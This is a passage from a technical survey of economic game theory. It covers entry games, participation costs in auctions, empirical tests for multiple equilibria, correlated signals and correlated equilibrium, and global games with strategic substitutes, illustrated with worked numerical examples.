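A concave distribution rules out asymmetric equilibria only if the lowest possible value is zero. For instance, if values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, F is flat up to 0.5 and then rises, so it is not concave over the whole range. Tan and Yilankaya note that asymmetric equilibria then appear. If the seller sets a reserve price, below which they won't sell, strict convexity no longer guarantees asymmetric equilibria at every participation cost.

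Asymmetric equilibria matter to the seller because the bidder with the highest value doesn't always win. He may stay out while someone with a lower value and a lower cutoff takes part. If the seller has chosen the best entry fee and reserve price for the symmetric equilibrium, an asymmetric one will generally bring in less revenue. Bidders who meet repeatedly could also use asymmetric equilibria to collude.

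Tan and Yilankaya find that when one group of bidders tends to have higher values than another, there is always an equilibrium in which the stronger group participates more readily. If both groups have concave value distributions, it is the only equilibrium in which members of a group behave alike. If the weaker group's distribution is strictly convex and the participation cost is high enough, there is also an equilibrium in which the weaker group participates more readily. *Second-Price Auctions with Different Participation Costs* similarly reports that when bidders differ in their costs, there is always an equilibrium in which those with lower costs use lower cutoffs, and it is unique if the distributions are concave.

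Participation costs can also be private. *Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions with Private Participation Costs* (Cao, Tan and colleagues, 2016) studies bidders who each privately know their own value and cost. When bidders are identical before learning these, it again finds a unique symmetric equilibrium and that asymmetric equilibria may also exist.

### Looking for multiple equilibria in market data

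Economists who estimate entry games usually see which firms entered each of many similar markets, but not the firms' private costs. They often assume that all the markets are in the same equilibrium. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates can be badly off.

In the two-firm example with δ = 1.5, suppose half the markets are at (0.9, 0) and half at (0, 0.9). Each firm then enters 45% of the time across all markets. An economist who knows that a firm makes 0.9 alone, and who assumes a single equilibrium, would solve 0.9 − 0.45δ = 0.45 and get δ = 1, which understates the loss from a rival's entry by a third.

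If private costs are independent and every market is in the same equilibrium, one firm's entry is independent of the other's, so both should enter in 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, of the markets. In the data, however, they never both enter.

de Paula and Tang (2012), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*, turn this into a statistical test. For markets with the same observed characteristics, they compare how often a firm enters alongside its rivals with how often it would if the decisions were independent. A significant difference is evidence of more than one equilibrium in the data.

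The sign of the difference also shows whether actions are substitutes or complements. Under strategic substitutes, a firm enters less often in equilibria where its rivals enter more, so combining data from several equilibria produces a negative correlation between firms' entry decisions. Under complements, the correlation is positive. de Paula and Tang applied the method to the timing of commercial breaks on American radio. Stations may want to run advertisements at the same time so that listeners gain nothing by switching. They found stronger incentives to coordinate during rush hour and in smaller markets, consistent with an earlier study by Sweeting.

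With three or more firms, some may behave the same way in every equilibrium. In one of de Paula and Tang's examples, three firms enter with probabilities of about 0.06, 0.78 and 0.01 in one equilibrium and 0.06, 0.01 and 0.78 in another. The entry decisions of a firm like the first are uncorrelated with those of its rivals. De Paula and Tang therefore test each firm separately and adjust for the number of tests.

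These tests can only detect equilibria that occur in the data. If every market is at (0.9, 0), the entry decisions are independent and the tests find no evidence of multiple equilibria, even though the game has two others. The economist also has to know which firm is which. If the labels "firm 1" and "firm 2" were assigned at random in each market, the same data would look like a mixture of (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9).

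### Conditions that firms see and economists don't

A more serious problem is that both firms may know something about a market that the economist doesn't, such as a planned housing development. Their decisions are then correlated even if there is only one equilibrium.

Suppose δ = 0.5, so the equilibrium is always unique. A firm that enters alone makes 0.9 in half the markets and 0.3 in the other half. The cutoffs are 0.6 in the good markets and 0.2 in the bad ones. Each firm enters 40% of the time overall, so both would enter 16% of the markets if their decisions were independent, but both enter 20%.

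That correlation is positive, while several equilibria in an entry game produce a negative one. The sign still can't show whether there are several equilibria, because some hidden conditions favour one firm over the other and also produce a negative correlation. If firm 1 makes 0.9 when it enters alone and firm 2 makes 0.6, the cutoffs are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose firm 1 has this advantage in half the markets and firm 2 has it in the rest. Each firm then enters half the time, but both enter in only 16% of the markets instead of 25%. An economist who can't see which firm has the advantage would wrongly conclude that there are several equilibria.

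Marcoux (2024), in *Sharp Test for Equilibrium Uniqueness in Discrete Games with Private Information*, addresses this with a proxy, an observed variable related to the hidden condition. Once the hidden condition is known, the proxy must not help predict the firms' decisions or which equilibrium they play. For a study of American pharmacy chains, Marcoux suggests using the number of business establishments in an area as a proxy for zoning restrictions. Zoning affects the chains' costs, but the number of other businesses should not affect those costs separately.

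The proxy changes how common each hidden condition is, but not what firms do under that condition. This limits the entry probabilities that could have produced the data. If there is one equilibrium for each hidden condition, the firms' decisions must also be independent given that condition. Marcoux checks whether any set of probabilities meets all these requirements and rejects a single equilibrium if none does. He assumes that the hidden condition takes a limited number of values, at most four when two firms each choose whether to enter, so a rejection could also mean that this assumption is wrong.

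In Marcoux's two-firm example, a rival's entry lowers one firm's profit by 4 and the other's by 3, and the private shocks are normal with standard deviation 1. The steepest possible slopes of the firms' best-reply curves are about 1.6 and 1.2. Their product is about 1.9, which exceeds 1, so multiple equilibria are possible. Whether they occur depends on how profitable the market is, because the curves may cross where they are flatter.

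de Paula and Tang (2020), in *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types*, take a different approach. Instead of comparing two firms in the same market, they compare one firm's decision in one market with the other firm's decision in a similar market nearby. A hidden condition that is specific to each market can't make these decisions move together. But if similar markets tend to be in the same equilibrium, and more than one equilibrium occurs, the decisions will be correlated. In the example with markets at (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), if neighbouring markets always share an equilibrium, firm 1 never enters a market when firm 2 enters the one next door. The method fails if the hidden condition affects the whole region.

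Economists can also estimate the firms' payoffs and check whether a hidden factor changes them. A factor that changes payoffs is a market condition, while one that changes only behaviour is a difference in equilibrium. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that this method, developed by Aguirregabiria and Mira, requires independent private information and a variable that affects one firm's payoff but not its rivals'. Marcoux's test doesn't require such a variable.

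Researchers can also test directly how much firms know about each other. In *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents*, Han, Kaido and Magnolfi (2026) used data on 1,810 American airline routes from early 2019 to test the hypothesis that airlines with a hub at one end of a route know their competitors' payoffs. They sorted the routes into 16 types and rejected this hypothesis for two of them under a conservative statistical correction and for seven under a less conservative one. All the rejections were on routes with large markets or a strong hub presence. On those routes, the usual assumption that airlines mainly know their own payoffs looks more reasonable. For the other types, failing to reject the hypothesis does not show that it is true.

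### Firms that choose how much to learn

All these models assume that a firm knows its own payoff from entering. In practice, a firm may have to pay for market research and may settle for a rough estimate. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (Jeong, 2025) models two firms that choose how precisely to learn their own payoffs before deciding whether to enter.

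The cost of information is proportional to how much it reduces a firm's uncertainty. If a market is equally likely to be good or bad, a signal that is right 80% of the time costs about ten times as much as one that is right 60% of the time. A firm gains nothing by paying to distinguish between two results that would lead to the same decision, so it buys a signal with at most two possible results, which amount to "enter" and "stay out".

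Jeong's model always has an equilibrium, but it may have several. His condition for uniqueness again limits how strongly the firms' entry probabilities respond to each other. When he applies the model to American airlines, he finds that low-cost carriers acquire less precise information than other airlines and spend less on it.

Differences in firms' private costs can remove asymmetric equilibria only if each firm knows its own cost. In the two-firm example with δ = 0.5, the only equilibrium is a cutoff of 0.6 for both firms. But if information is so expensive that neither firm learns its own entry cost, each bases its decision on the average cost of 0.5. A firm then expects to make 0.4 if it enters alone and to lose 0.1 if its rival enters too. The game now has two equilibria in which exactly one firm enters, and a symmetric one in which each enters with probability 0.8.

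## How correlation between signals changes the number of symmetric equilibria

An entry game with independent private costs has exactly one symmetric cutoff. When players' signals are correlated, it can have several symmetric equilibria, or none in pure strategies, even though entry decisions are still strategic substitutes.

### An example with two signals

Suppose two firms can enter a market. A firm earns 1 if it enters alone, −1 if both enter and 0 if it stays out. Before deciding, each firm privately sees a signal, H or L, each equally likely. The two signals agree with probability s. A firm earns 0.2 more from entering if its own signal is H and 0.2 less if it is L.

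A firm that expects its rival to enter with probability q gains 1.2 − 2q from entering after H and 0.8 − 2q after L, so it enters after H if q is below 0.6 and after L if q is below 0.4. The firms can't both always enter in equilibrium, because each would lose money after either signal. They also can't both always stay out, because a lone entrant would profit after either signal. That leaves two pure rules, entering only after H and entering only after L.

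Suppose both firms enter only on H. A firm that sees H expects its rival to enter with probability s, so entering is optimal if 1.2 − 2s ≥ 0. A firm that sees L expects its rival to enter with probability 1 − s, so staying out is optimal if 0.8 − 2(1 − s) ≤ 0. Both conditions reduce to s ≤ 0.6.

Now suppose both firms enter only on L. Entering after L is optimal if 0.8 − 2s ≥ 0, and staying out after H is optimal if 1.2 − 2(1 − s) ≤ 0. Both conditions reduce to s ≤ 0.4. In this equilibrium the firms enter after the signal that makes entry less profitable, which no cutoff strategy would do. A firm that sees L knows that its rival has probably seen H and will stay out.

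There are thus two symmetric pure equilibria when s is at most 0.4, one when s is between 0.4 and 0.6, and none when s is higher. Each firm wants to do the opposite of its rival. If the signals usually disagree, two firms that follow the same rule usually do opposite things, so each has a reason to follow the same rule as the other. But if the signals usually agree, following the same rule usually makes both firms enter or both stay out, so each has a reason to switch to a different rule.

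If two firms are each dealt one card from a deck with equal numbers of H and L cards, their signals disagree more often than independent signals would. With two of each, the cards match a third of the time, and both "enter on H" and "enter on L" are equilibria. With three of each, they match 40% of the time, which is just low enough for "enter on L" to remain an equilibrium. With four of each, they match 43% of the time, and only "enter on H" is an equilibrium.

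### The mixed equilibrium

A symmetric equilibrium still exists when s is above 0.6, but the firms have to randomise. Let h be the probability that a firm enters after H and l the probability that it enters after L. A firm is indifferent after both signals if

sh + (1 − s)l = 0.6 and (1 − s)h + sl = 0.4.

Adding the two equations gives h + l = 1, and subtracting the second from the first gives (2s − 1)(h − l) = 0.2. So

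h = 0.5 + 0.1/(2s − 1) and l = 0.5 − 0.1/(2s − 1).

These are probabilities between 0 and 1 only if s is at least 0.6 or at most 0.4. No other symmetric equilibrium involves randomising.

| Chance that the signals agree | Symmetric pure equilibria | Symmetric mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Enter on H; enter on L | Enter 25% of the time after H, 75% after L |
| 0.5 | Enter on H | None |
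| 0.8 | None | Enter 67% of the time after H, 33% after L |
| 1 | None | Enter 60% of the time after H, 40% after L |

Counting the mixed equilibrium, there are three symmetric equilibria when s is below 0.4 and one when s is above 0.4. At s = 0.3 the mixed equilibrium is unstable because, if the rival entered slightly more often after H and slightly less often after L, a firm would want to shift its own behaviour in the same direction. At s = 0.8 the firm would want to shift in the opposite direction, which pushes behaviour back towards equilibrium.

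More similar signals also make the symmetric equilibrium less profitable. When both firms enter on H, each expects to earn 0.6 − s, which falls from 0.3 at s = 0.3 to zero at s = 0.6. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm expects to earn zero.

Correlation has the opposite effect when firms can take different roles. At any s, there is an equilibrium in which one firm always enters and the other never does. From s = 0.6 upwards, there is also an equilibrium in which one firm enters on H and the other on L. When the signals always agree, exactly one firm enters every time in this second equilibrium, and the two firms expect to earn 0.6 and 0.4.

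### Signals that don't affect payoffs

If the signal has no effect on profits, the gain from entering is 1 − 2q after either signal. "Enter on H" and "enter on L" are then both equilibria when s is at most 0.5, and neither is an equilibrium when s is higher. Entering with probability 0.5, whatever the signal, is an equilibrium at every s. The signals can still change what the firms do, because each signal helps a firm predict its rival's decision.

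Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced what is now called correlated equilibrium. Players receive private information unrelated to their payoffs, then play an equilibrium of the game that includes this information. Forges and Ray (2024), in a review of the same title, explain an equivalent definition. A mediator draws an action for each player from a known joint probability distribution and privately tells each player his own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player does best by obeying when the others obey.

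In the two-firm game without the 0.2 adjustment, let p be the probability that both firms enter, r the probability that neither does, and q the probability of each outcome with a single entrant. A firm told by the mediator to enter is willing to obey if q ≥ p, and a firm told to stay out is willing to obey if q ≥ r. "Enter on H" gives p = r = s/2 and q = (1 − s)/2, so these inequalities again require s ≤ 0.5. The mediator maximizes the firms' joint payoff by tossing a fair coin to pick one entrant. Each firm then has an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with zero in the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

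Players can sometimes make better use of private information than a coin toss between two pure equilibria. Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026), in *Extreme Equilibria*, analyse a version of chicken, in which two players each choose to be aggressive or yield. Each gets 0 if both are aggressive and 3 if both yield. If only one is aggressive, he gets 4 and the other gets 1. Their payoffs total 5 in either pure equilibrium and 4 in the mixed one.

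Aumann described a device that does better. It draws A, B or C with equal chance. The first player learns only whether A was drawn, and the second learns only whether C was drawn. Each player is aggressive if his letter was drawn and yields otherwise. A player whose letter was not drawn thinks the other is equally likely to be aggressive or to yield, so he expects 2 from either action and may as well yield. The expected total is 16/3, which is more than 5 because a third of the time both players yield. The device would fail if both players saw the letter, because after a B each would know that the other would yield.

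Rudov and colleagues prove that, in almost all games, a mediator could improve on the total payoff of any Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomise. This is partly because a mediator needs relatively few combinations of actions. With n players and two actions each, the requirement that players be willing to follow the mediator's recommendations imposes at most 2n conditions, so a mediator maximising an expected payoff never needs more than 2n + 1 combinations. If everyone randomises independently, all 2^n combinations occur. With six players, that is 64 combinations when 13 would be enough.

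In the six-player game with a capacity of 2.1, a mediator could pick one entrant at random 88% of the time and two entrants the other 12%, telling each player only whether to enter. Each player would then expect to earn $8.33, compared with $8 in the symmetric mixed equilibrium. The mediator couldn't always pick just one, because a player told to stay out would then know there was still room for him. A Nash equilibrium in which one player always enters and the others each enter 2.5% of the time has almost the same total gain, but that one player receives all of it.

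### Signals from a common source

Dealing cards and sending private instructions both require someone who can give different messages to different players. Often there is no such person, and players observe the same world for themselves. Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I*, ask what identical players can do in that case. In their example, two players base their actions on tomorrow's weather, and each makes his own forecast from his own measurements. They use the same instruments and interpret the readings in the same way, so their actions can differ only because of independent measurement errors. Their signals are therefore independent and identically distributed conditional on the hidden variable, which here is the weather.

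Such signals can't disagree more often than independent ones. If each firm sees H with probability a when the hidden variable takes a given value, the signals agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is at least one half. Stein and colleagues show that the probabilities p, q and r must then satisfy pr ≥ q². Obedience requires q to be at least as large as both p and r, so all three must equal 1/4. In the only remaining equilibrium, each firm enters half the time, independently of the other.

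A similar argument covers signals that affect payoffs and any number of players, as long as each extra entrant lowers an entrant's payoff by a fixed amount. Suppose two different rules are both symmetric equilibria, and let d(x) be the entry probability after signal x under the first rule minus that under the second. Where d(x) is positive, a player with signal x is willing to enter under the first rule and willing to stay out under the second. He must therefore expect no more entry from the others under the first rule than under the second. In other words, the average of d over another player's signal, given x, is zero or negative. Where d(x) is negative, that average is zero or positive. Multiplying by d(x) and averaging over x gives

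E[d(X₁)d(X₂)] ≤ 0,

where X₁ and X₂ are two players' signals. But if the signals are independent once the hidden variable θ is known, the left side equals the average of (E[d(X₁) | θ])², which can't be negative. It must be zero, so both rules give the same probability of entry for every value of the hidden variable. They can differ only at signals where a player is indifferent.

There is therefore essentially one symmetric equilibrium when players learn from a common source, but it need not be a cutoff equilibrium. Suppose two surveys report whether demand is high or low, and each is right 90% of the time. They agree 82% of the time, so if the effect of a signal on profits is still 0.2, the only symmetric equilibrium is mixed. "Enter on H" stops being an equilibrium once the surveys are more than about 72% accurate. A symmetric cutoff equilibrium can also fail to exist when each signal is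 a common state plus a normally distributed error.

### More similar information

*Similarity of Information in Games* contains a general theorem about the pattern in the pure equilibria of the H/L example. The paper defines a congestion game as a two-action game in which a player with signal x gains

α(x) + β(x)h(A)

from participating when A others participate, where h rises with A and β(x) is negative. The game is affine if h is a straight line. In the H/L example, h(A) = A, α is 1.2 or 0.8, and β is −2.

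The paper then compares joint distributions of signals that leave each player's own chance of every signal unchanged. Signals are more similar under one distribution than under another if a player who sees x thinks any other player is at least as likely to have seen x under the first distribution as under the second, and no more likely to have seen any other particular signal. The paper calls this order "concentration along the diagonal" (CAD), because matching signals lie on the diagonal of a table of joint probabilities. Equivalently, for every set of signals containing his own, a player thinks each other player is at least as likely to have a signal in that set under the first distribution as under the second.

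The theorem is that making information more CAD-similar can remove symmetric pure equilibria from an affine congestion game but cannot add them. This is because any rule that is an equilibrium when information is more similar remains one when information is less similar. With less similar information, a player whose signal leads him to enter under the rule expects fewer others to enter, so he has more reason to enter. A player whose signal leads him to stay out expects more others to enter, so he has more reason to stay out.

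Conversely, if one distribution is not more CAD-similar than another, some affine congestion game has a symmetric pure equilibrium under the first that is not an equilibrium under the second.

The H/L example fits the theorem. Raising s makes the signals more CAD-similar, and the set of symmetric pure equilibria shrinks from two rules to one and then to none. The theorem does not cover mixed equilibria, and the mixed equilibrium at s = 0.8 is not an equilibrium at any other value of s. The paper also assumes that different signals imply different payoffs. Without this assumption, splitting each signal into a red and a blue version could change the ranking without changing anything relevant to payoffs.

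### Why correlation is the wrong measure

With three or more possible signals, information can become more correlated without becoming more CAD-similar. The paper shows this with a bank run, but an entry game can show it too. Suppose two firms each see a low, medium or high signal with equal chance, and a firm that enters alone earns 0.6, 1.2 or 1.8, respectively. If both enter, each earns 2 less. When the signals are independent, there is no symmetric pure equilibrium.

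Now let the joint probabilities be as follows.

| | Rival sees low | Rival sees medium | Rival sees high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm sees low | 2/18 | 3/18 | 1/18 |
| Firm sees medium | 3/18 | 0 | 3/18 |
| Firm sees high | 1/18 | 3/18 | 2/18 |

If low, medium and high signals are coded as 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between the firms' signals has risen from 0 to 1/6, because opposite extremes have become rarer. Greater correlation has added an equilibrium, "enter on medium or high", because a firm with a medium signal now knows that its rival does not have one, and so expects the rival to enter with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3.

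The CAD order compares only the expected number of other players with a signal in a given set. That is enough if each entrant lowers payoffs by the same amount, but not if a market has a fixed number of places. For other congestion games, the paper uses a stronger order, sCAD. Under sCAD, for every set containing a player's own signal and every number m, the chance that at least m other players have a signal in the set must be at least as high as before.

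Two distributions from the paper show the difference. Three players each see a good or a bad signal with equal chance. In the first distribution, exactly one player sees a good signal with probability 3/4, and all three do with probability 1/4. In the second, nobody does with probability 1/3, exactly two do with probability 1/2, and all three do with probability 1/6. The second is more CAD-similar, since a player with a good signal expects 1.33 others to have one instead of 1. But the probability that both others have a good signal, given that she has one, falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

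Suppose the market has two places. Each entrant wins a prize of 1 if no more than two enter, and entry costs 0.6 after a good signal and more than 1 after a bad one. If everyone enters on a good signal, an entrant wins the prize with probability 1/2 under the first distribution and 2/3 under the second. Only the second probability exceeds 0.6, so "enter on good" is an equilibrium only under the second distribution, even though signals are more CAD-similar there.

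### The opposite result for coordination

In coordination games, where actions are strategic complements, making the players' signals more similar adds symmetric pure equilibria. Suppose the payoffs in the H/L example are reversed, so that entering together pays 1 and entering alone pays −1, with the same 0.2 adjustment. Then "enter on H" is an equilibrium if s ≥ 0.4, and "enter on L" is one if s ≥ 0.6. Always entering and never entering are equilibria at every s.

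| Chance that the signals agree | Pure symmetric equilibria of the entry game | Pure symmetric equilibria of the coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Enter on H; enter on L | Always enter; never enter |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | Enter on H | Always enter; never enter; enter on H |
| Above 0.6 | None | Always enter; never enter; enter on H; enter on L |

*Similarity of Information in Games* proves that one information structure is more CAD-similar than another exactly when it preserves every symmetric pure equilibrium of every affine coordination game in which players know their own payoffs. More similar information can therefore raise the highest equilibrium participation and lower the lowest. A regulator who fears the worst equilibrium in a bank run would want depositors to have less similar information, while one who expects the best equilibrium would want them to have more similar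 information.

Protests combine both kinds of incentive, because people want enough others to join but also want to stay home while others take the risk. The paper cites related work by its own authors, in which more similar information increases participation when a regime is hard to overthrow and reduces it when the regime is easy to overthrow.

Players may also receive signals about each other's signals. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2018) adds such signals to a two-player coordination game. When these added signals are precise enough, the game has several equilibria in which one player relies mainly on what he knows about the payoffs and the other mainly on what he knows about the first player's information.

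## Noisy signals about a common market state

Firms considering the same market usually have evidence about the same thing, such as how many customers live nearby. Economists model this as a global game. The market has a state that no firm observes, and each firm privately sees a signal equal to that state plus its own error. The signals are correlated because a better state raises every firm's signal.

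Economists first used global games to remove multiple equilibria from games with strategic complements. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, illustrate this with an example from Carlsson and van Damme, who introduced these games in 1993. Two players each decide whether to invest. Investing yields θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if he doesn't, while not investing yields 0. If both players know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, the game has two pure equilibria, one where both invest and one where neither does. If each player instead sees only a noisy signal of θ, however accurate, and considers every θ equally likely beforehand, the only strategy that survives repeated elimination of dominated strategies is to invest when the signal is above 1/2.

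A player whose signal is above 1 invests whatever the other does. A player whose signal is just below 1 therefore invests too, because he thinks the other's signal is as likely to be above his own as below it. Repeating this step shows that players invest at every signal above 1/2. The same reasoning, starting from signals below 0, shows that they do not invest at signals below 1/2.

Suppose a firm earns θ if it enters a market alone and θ − 1 if its rival enters too. A good signal about θ raises what the firm expects to earn for any given number of entrants, but it also suggests that the rival has seen one too and will enter. If the signals' errors are small, a slightly better signal can raise the probability that the rival enters so much that entering becomes less attractive. Correlated contribution costs cause a similar problem in public-good games.

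### When a cutoff equilibrium exists

Morris and Shin (2005), in *Notes on Strategic Substitutes and Complements in Global Games*, calculate how strong the crowding can be before a cutoff equilibrium disappears. Their model has so many firms that no single one affects the total. Each firm knows its own value v of entering an empty market. These values are normally distributed around the market state θ with precision β, where precision means one over the variance. Nobody knows θ, but everyone knows that it comes from a normal distribution with mean m and precision α. An entrant loses δ times the fraction of firms that enter, so by entering a firm gains

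v − δ × (fraction entering).

Morris and Shin write the same game with the actions reversed. Entering is their action 0, their constant c is −δ, and their x, the payoff from staying out, is −v.

A firm's value is also its signal about the market. A firm with value v estimates the state as (αm + βv)/(α + β). From its point of view, any other firm's value is normally distributed around that estimate with precision β(α + β)/(α + 2β). If the others enter when their values are above a cutoff t, the firm's expected gain from entering is therefore

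v − δΦ( √(β(α + β)/(α + 2β)) · [(αm + βv)/(α + β) − t] ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A firm whose value is exactly t must be indifferent, and setting v = t gives

t = δΦ(κ(m − t)), where κ = α√(β/((α + β)(α + 2β))).

The left side rises with t and the right side falls, so there is only one candidate for a symmetric cutoff.

With independent costs, that would complete the proof. Here v appears twice in the expected gain, once as the firm's own value and once in its estimate of the crowd. The expected crowd grows fastest where the normal curve is steepest, and there the gain changes with v at the rate

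1 − δ√(β³/(2π(α + β)(α + 2β))).

If this rate is positive or zero, firms above the cutoff gain by entering and firms below it don't, so the cutoff is an equilibrium. If it is negative, there is a prior mean, m = δ/2, at which firms just above the cutoff lose by entering. A cutoff equilibrium therefore exists for every m exactly when

δ ≤ √(2π(α + β)(α + 2β)/β³).

### What players can work out by elimination

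Firms with negative values never enter, and firms with values above δ always do. Starting from these facts, repeated elimination narrows the range of values at which a firm's choice is still open. It can get stuck at two values, L and H, with L below H. A firm with value L is indifferent if the others use the cutoff H, and a firm with value H is indifferent if the others use the cutoff L. Morris and Shin show that no such pair exists, whatever m is, exactly when

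δ ≤ √(2π(α + β)/(β(α + 2β))).

The game is then dominance solvable. The table gives both limits for β = 1. It also gives the limit for dominance solvability when entrants help each other, in which case δ measures a benefit instead of a loss.

| Prior precision α | Substitutes: dominance solvable up to δ = | Substitutes: cutoff equilibrium up to δ = | Complements: dominance solvable up to δ = |
|---|---|---|---|
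| Near 0 | 1.77 | 3.54 | No limit |
| 1 | 2.05 | 6.14 | 6.14 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 28.8 | 2.88 |
| Infinite | 2.51 | No limit | 2.51 |

In Morris and Shin's notation, when the prior is nearly uninformative, the game is dominance solvable down to c = −1.77 and has a cutoff equilibrium down to c = −3.54. A sentence in the notes reverses the limits for cutoff equilibria, but the table follows the formulas. In the last row everybody knows the state, so the values are independent. The limit of 2.51 then comes from the familiar slope condition, because a normal density with variance 1 never exceeds 1/2.51.

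As α falls, players know less about the state of the whole market, which makes dominance solvability easier under complements and harder under substitutes. Guesnerie (2005), in *Strategic Substitutabilities versus Strategic Complementarities*, had made this point about incomplete information, and Morris and Shin wrote their notes in response. Guesnerie asks when people can reach an equilibrium purely by reasoning about each other. In one of his examples, farmers plant less when they expect a large total crop and therefore a low price. The game has only one equilibrium, but the farmers may be unable to work it out.

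Correlation causes the opposite effects. Two firms' values have correlation ρ = β/(α + β), and a firm raises its estimate of the others' values by ρ when its own value is higher by one. Under substitutes, a firm at H faces others who use the low cutoff L, so it expects a larger crowd than a firm at L does. It also thinks the others' values are higher by ρ(H − L), which makes the expected crowd larger still. The difference between the two firms' expectations therefore depends on (1 + ρ)(H − L).

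Under complements, elimination can stop before L and H meet only if both are symmetric cutoffs. Moving from L to H then raises both the others' cutoff and their estimated values, and these changes partly cancel. The difference in expectations depends on (1 − ρ)(H − L). As ρ approaches 1, a firm at either cutoff expects about half of the others to be above it, so L and H can't differ.

Guesnerie's pattern depends on firms knowing their own values. Morris and Shin also consider a version in which every firm earns the state θ itself, less the loss from crowding, and v is only a signal about θ. The condition for dominance solvability under substitutes then becomes

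δ ≤ √(2πβ/((α + β)(α + 2β))).

With β = 1, this limit is 1.77 when the prior is nearly uninformative, 1.02 when α = 1 and 0.22 when α = 10. More uncertainty about the market now makes elimination easier. If the prior is precise, a firm's signal hardly changes its estimate of profits, so firms with very different signals have almost the same incentive to enter.

### Misjudging the size of the crowd

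Even when the game is dominance solvable, firms can be systematically wrong about how many others will enter. Take α = β = 1, δ = 2 and m = 1, which gives a cutoff of 1. If the state is 2, 84% of firms have values above the cutoff and enter, but only 72% would enter if they knew the state. A firm with an average value of 2 estimates the state as 1.5, halfway between its own value and the prior mean, so it underestimates its competition. Entrants with values below 1.68 lose money. If the state is 0, firms overestimate their competition, and 16% enter instead of 28%.

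*Entry under placement uncertainty* (Roy, Singh and Weninger, 2024) studies this problem in an industry with a production quota or a cap-and-trade scheme. Each firm knows its own costs but not how they rank among those of other potential entrants. The paper's model with a continuum of firms has a unique symmetric equilibrium in cutoff strategies and is dominance solvable. From society's point of view, too many firms enter when average costs are low. The working-paper version adds that too few enter in the opposite conditions.

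### What happens when signals are very precise

Very accurate signals make global games useful under complements, but they eliminate the symmetric cutoff equilibrium under substitutes. Suppose the prior is uninformative and the errors have standard deviation σ, so β = 1/σ². The limits on δ are then 3.54σ for a cutoff equilibrium and 1.77σ for dominance solvability. Both go to zero as the errors shrink.

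With an uninformative prior, a firm's best estimate of the state is its own signal, so the calculation is the same whether the firm earns its own value or the state. The same calculation also applies to two firms, with the probability that the rival enters replacing the fraction of firms entering. The results below are for two firms that each earn θ if they enter alone and θ − 1 if both enter, so δ = 1.

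| Standard deviation of the errors | Symmetric equilibrium | Asymmetric equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.56 | Cutoff of 0.5 | None |
| Between 0.28 and 0.56 | Cutoff of 0.5 | Yes |
| Below 0.28 | Not a cutoff | Yes |

At σ = 0.4, for example, one asymmetric equilibrium has cutoffs of about 0.06 and 0.94, the values L and H at which elimination stops.

Suppose σ = 0.1 and both firms used the cutoff of 0.5. A firm with a signal of 0.7 would see a 92% chance that its rival enters, so it would expect to lose 0.22 by entering. A firm with a signal of 0.3 would see an 8% chance that its rival enters, so it would expect to gain 0.22 by entering. Both would therefore want to do the opposite of what the cutoff prescribes.

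A symmetric equilibrium still exists, but its form depends on the distribution of the errors. With normal errors and σ = 0.2, it looks like this:

| Signal | What a firm does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.34 | Stays out |
| 0.34 to 0.50 | Enters |
| 0.50 to 0.66 | Stays out |
| Above 0.66 | Enters |

A firm with a signal of 0.6 stays out, although it would have entered at 0.4, because the higher signal makes it think its rival's signal is more likely to be above 0.66. The firms don't randomise. With normal errors, the expected crowd varies so smoothly with the signal that if firms were indifferent over a whole interval of signals, they would have to be indifferent at every signal, but a firm with a signal above 1 strictly prefers to enter.

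The entry rate rises smoothly with the state, even though this rule looks erratic. Each firm enters 29% of the time when the state is 0.3, 40% when it is 0.4 and 50% when it is 0.5. These rates are almost the same as in the symmetric mixed equilibrium when both firms know the state θ, where each enters with probability θ. But real firms would be unlikely to discover the rule, because the incentive to follow it is tiny. A firm with a signal between 0.34 and 0.66 loses less than 0.001 by doing the opposite.

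When errors are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, firms do randomise, and their probability of entry rises in steps with the signal. Firms never enter at signals below 0.1. They enter 20% of the time between 0.1 and 0.3, 40% between 0.3 and 0.5, 60% between 0.5 and 0.7 and 80% between 0.7 and 0.9, and they always enter above 0.9. A firm with a signal of 0.2, for instance, expects its rival to enter 20% of the time, so it is indifferent between entering and staying out. For states θ between 0 and 1, the entry rate equals θ.

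In both examples, there is essentially no other symmetric equilibrium, because the signals come from a common source and crowding is linear. Precise signals therefore don't create several symmetric equilibria, but they can make the only one hard to recognise. (Smaller errors also don't make signals more similar in the sense of *Similarity of Information in Games*, since they make nearby but different signals more likely, so a pure equilibrium can appear that did not exist with larger errors.)

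### Weak correlation and widely spread values

Mason and Valentinyi (2003), in *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information*, show that the limit for cutoff equilibria applies to much more than linear crowding. They also assume a continuum of players and normally distributed values, with standard deviation τ and correlation ρ. But the number of entrants can affect payoffs in any continuous way, helping at some levels and hurting at others, as long as the effect always stays within a range of width k. A player's best reply to any strategy of the others is then a cutoff if

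k < τ√(2π) · √(1 − ρ²)/ρ.

In the linear entry game k equals δ, and this is the same limit as Morris and Shin's.

Below the limit, every best reply is a cutoff, and all firms have the same best cutoff because each is a negligible part of the same crowd. The symmetric equilibrium is therefore the only equilibrium of any kind in the large entry game. With β = 1 and an uninformative prior, this holds for δ up to 3.54, whereas elimination finds the equilibrium only up to 1.77. Between these limits, two firms can have asymmetric equilibria because each faces only the other, which may use a different cutoff.

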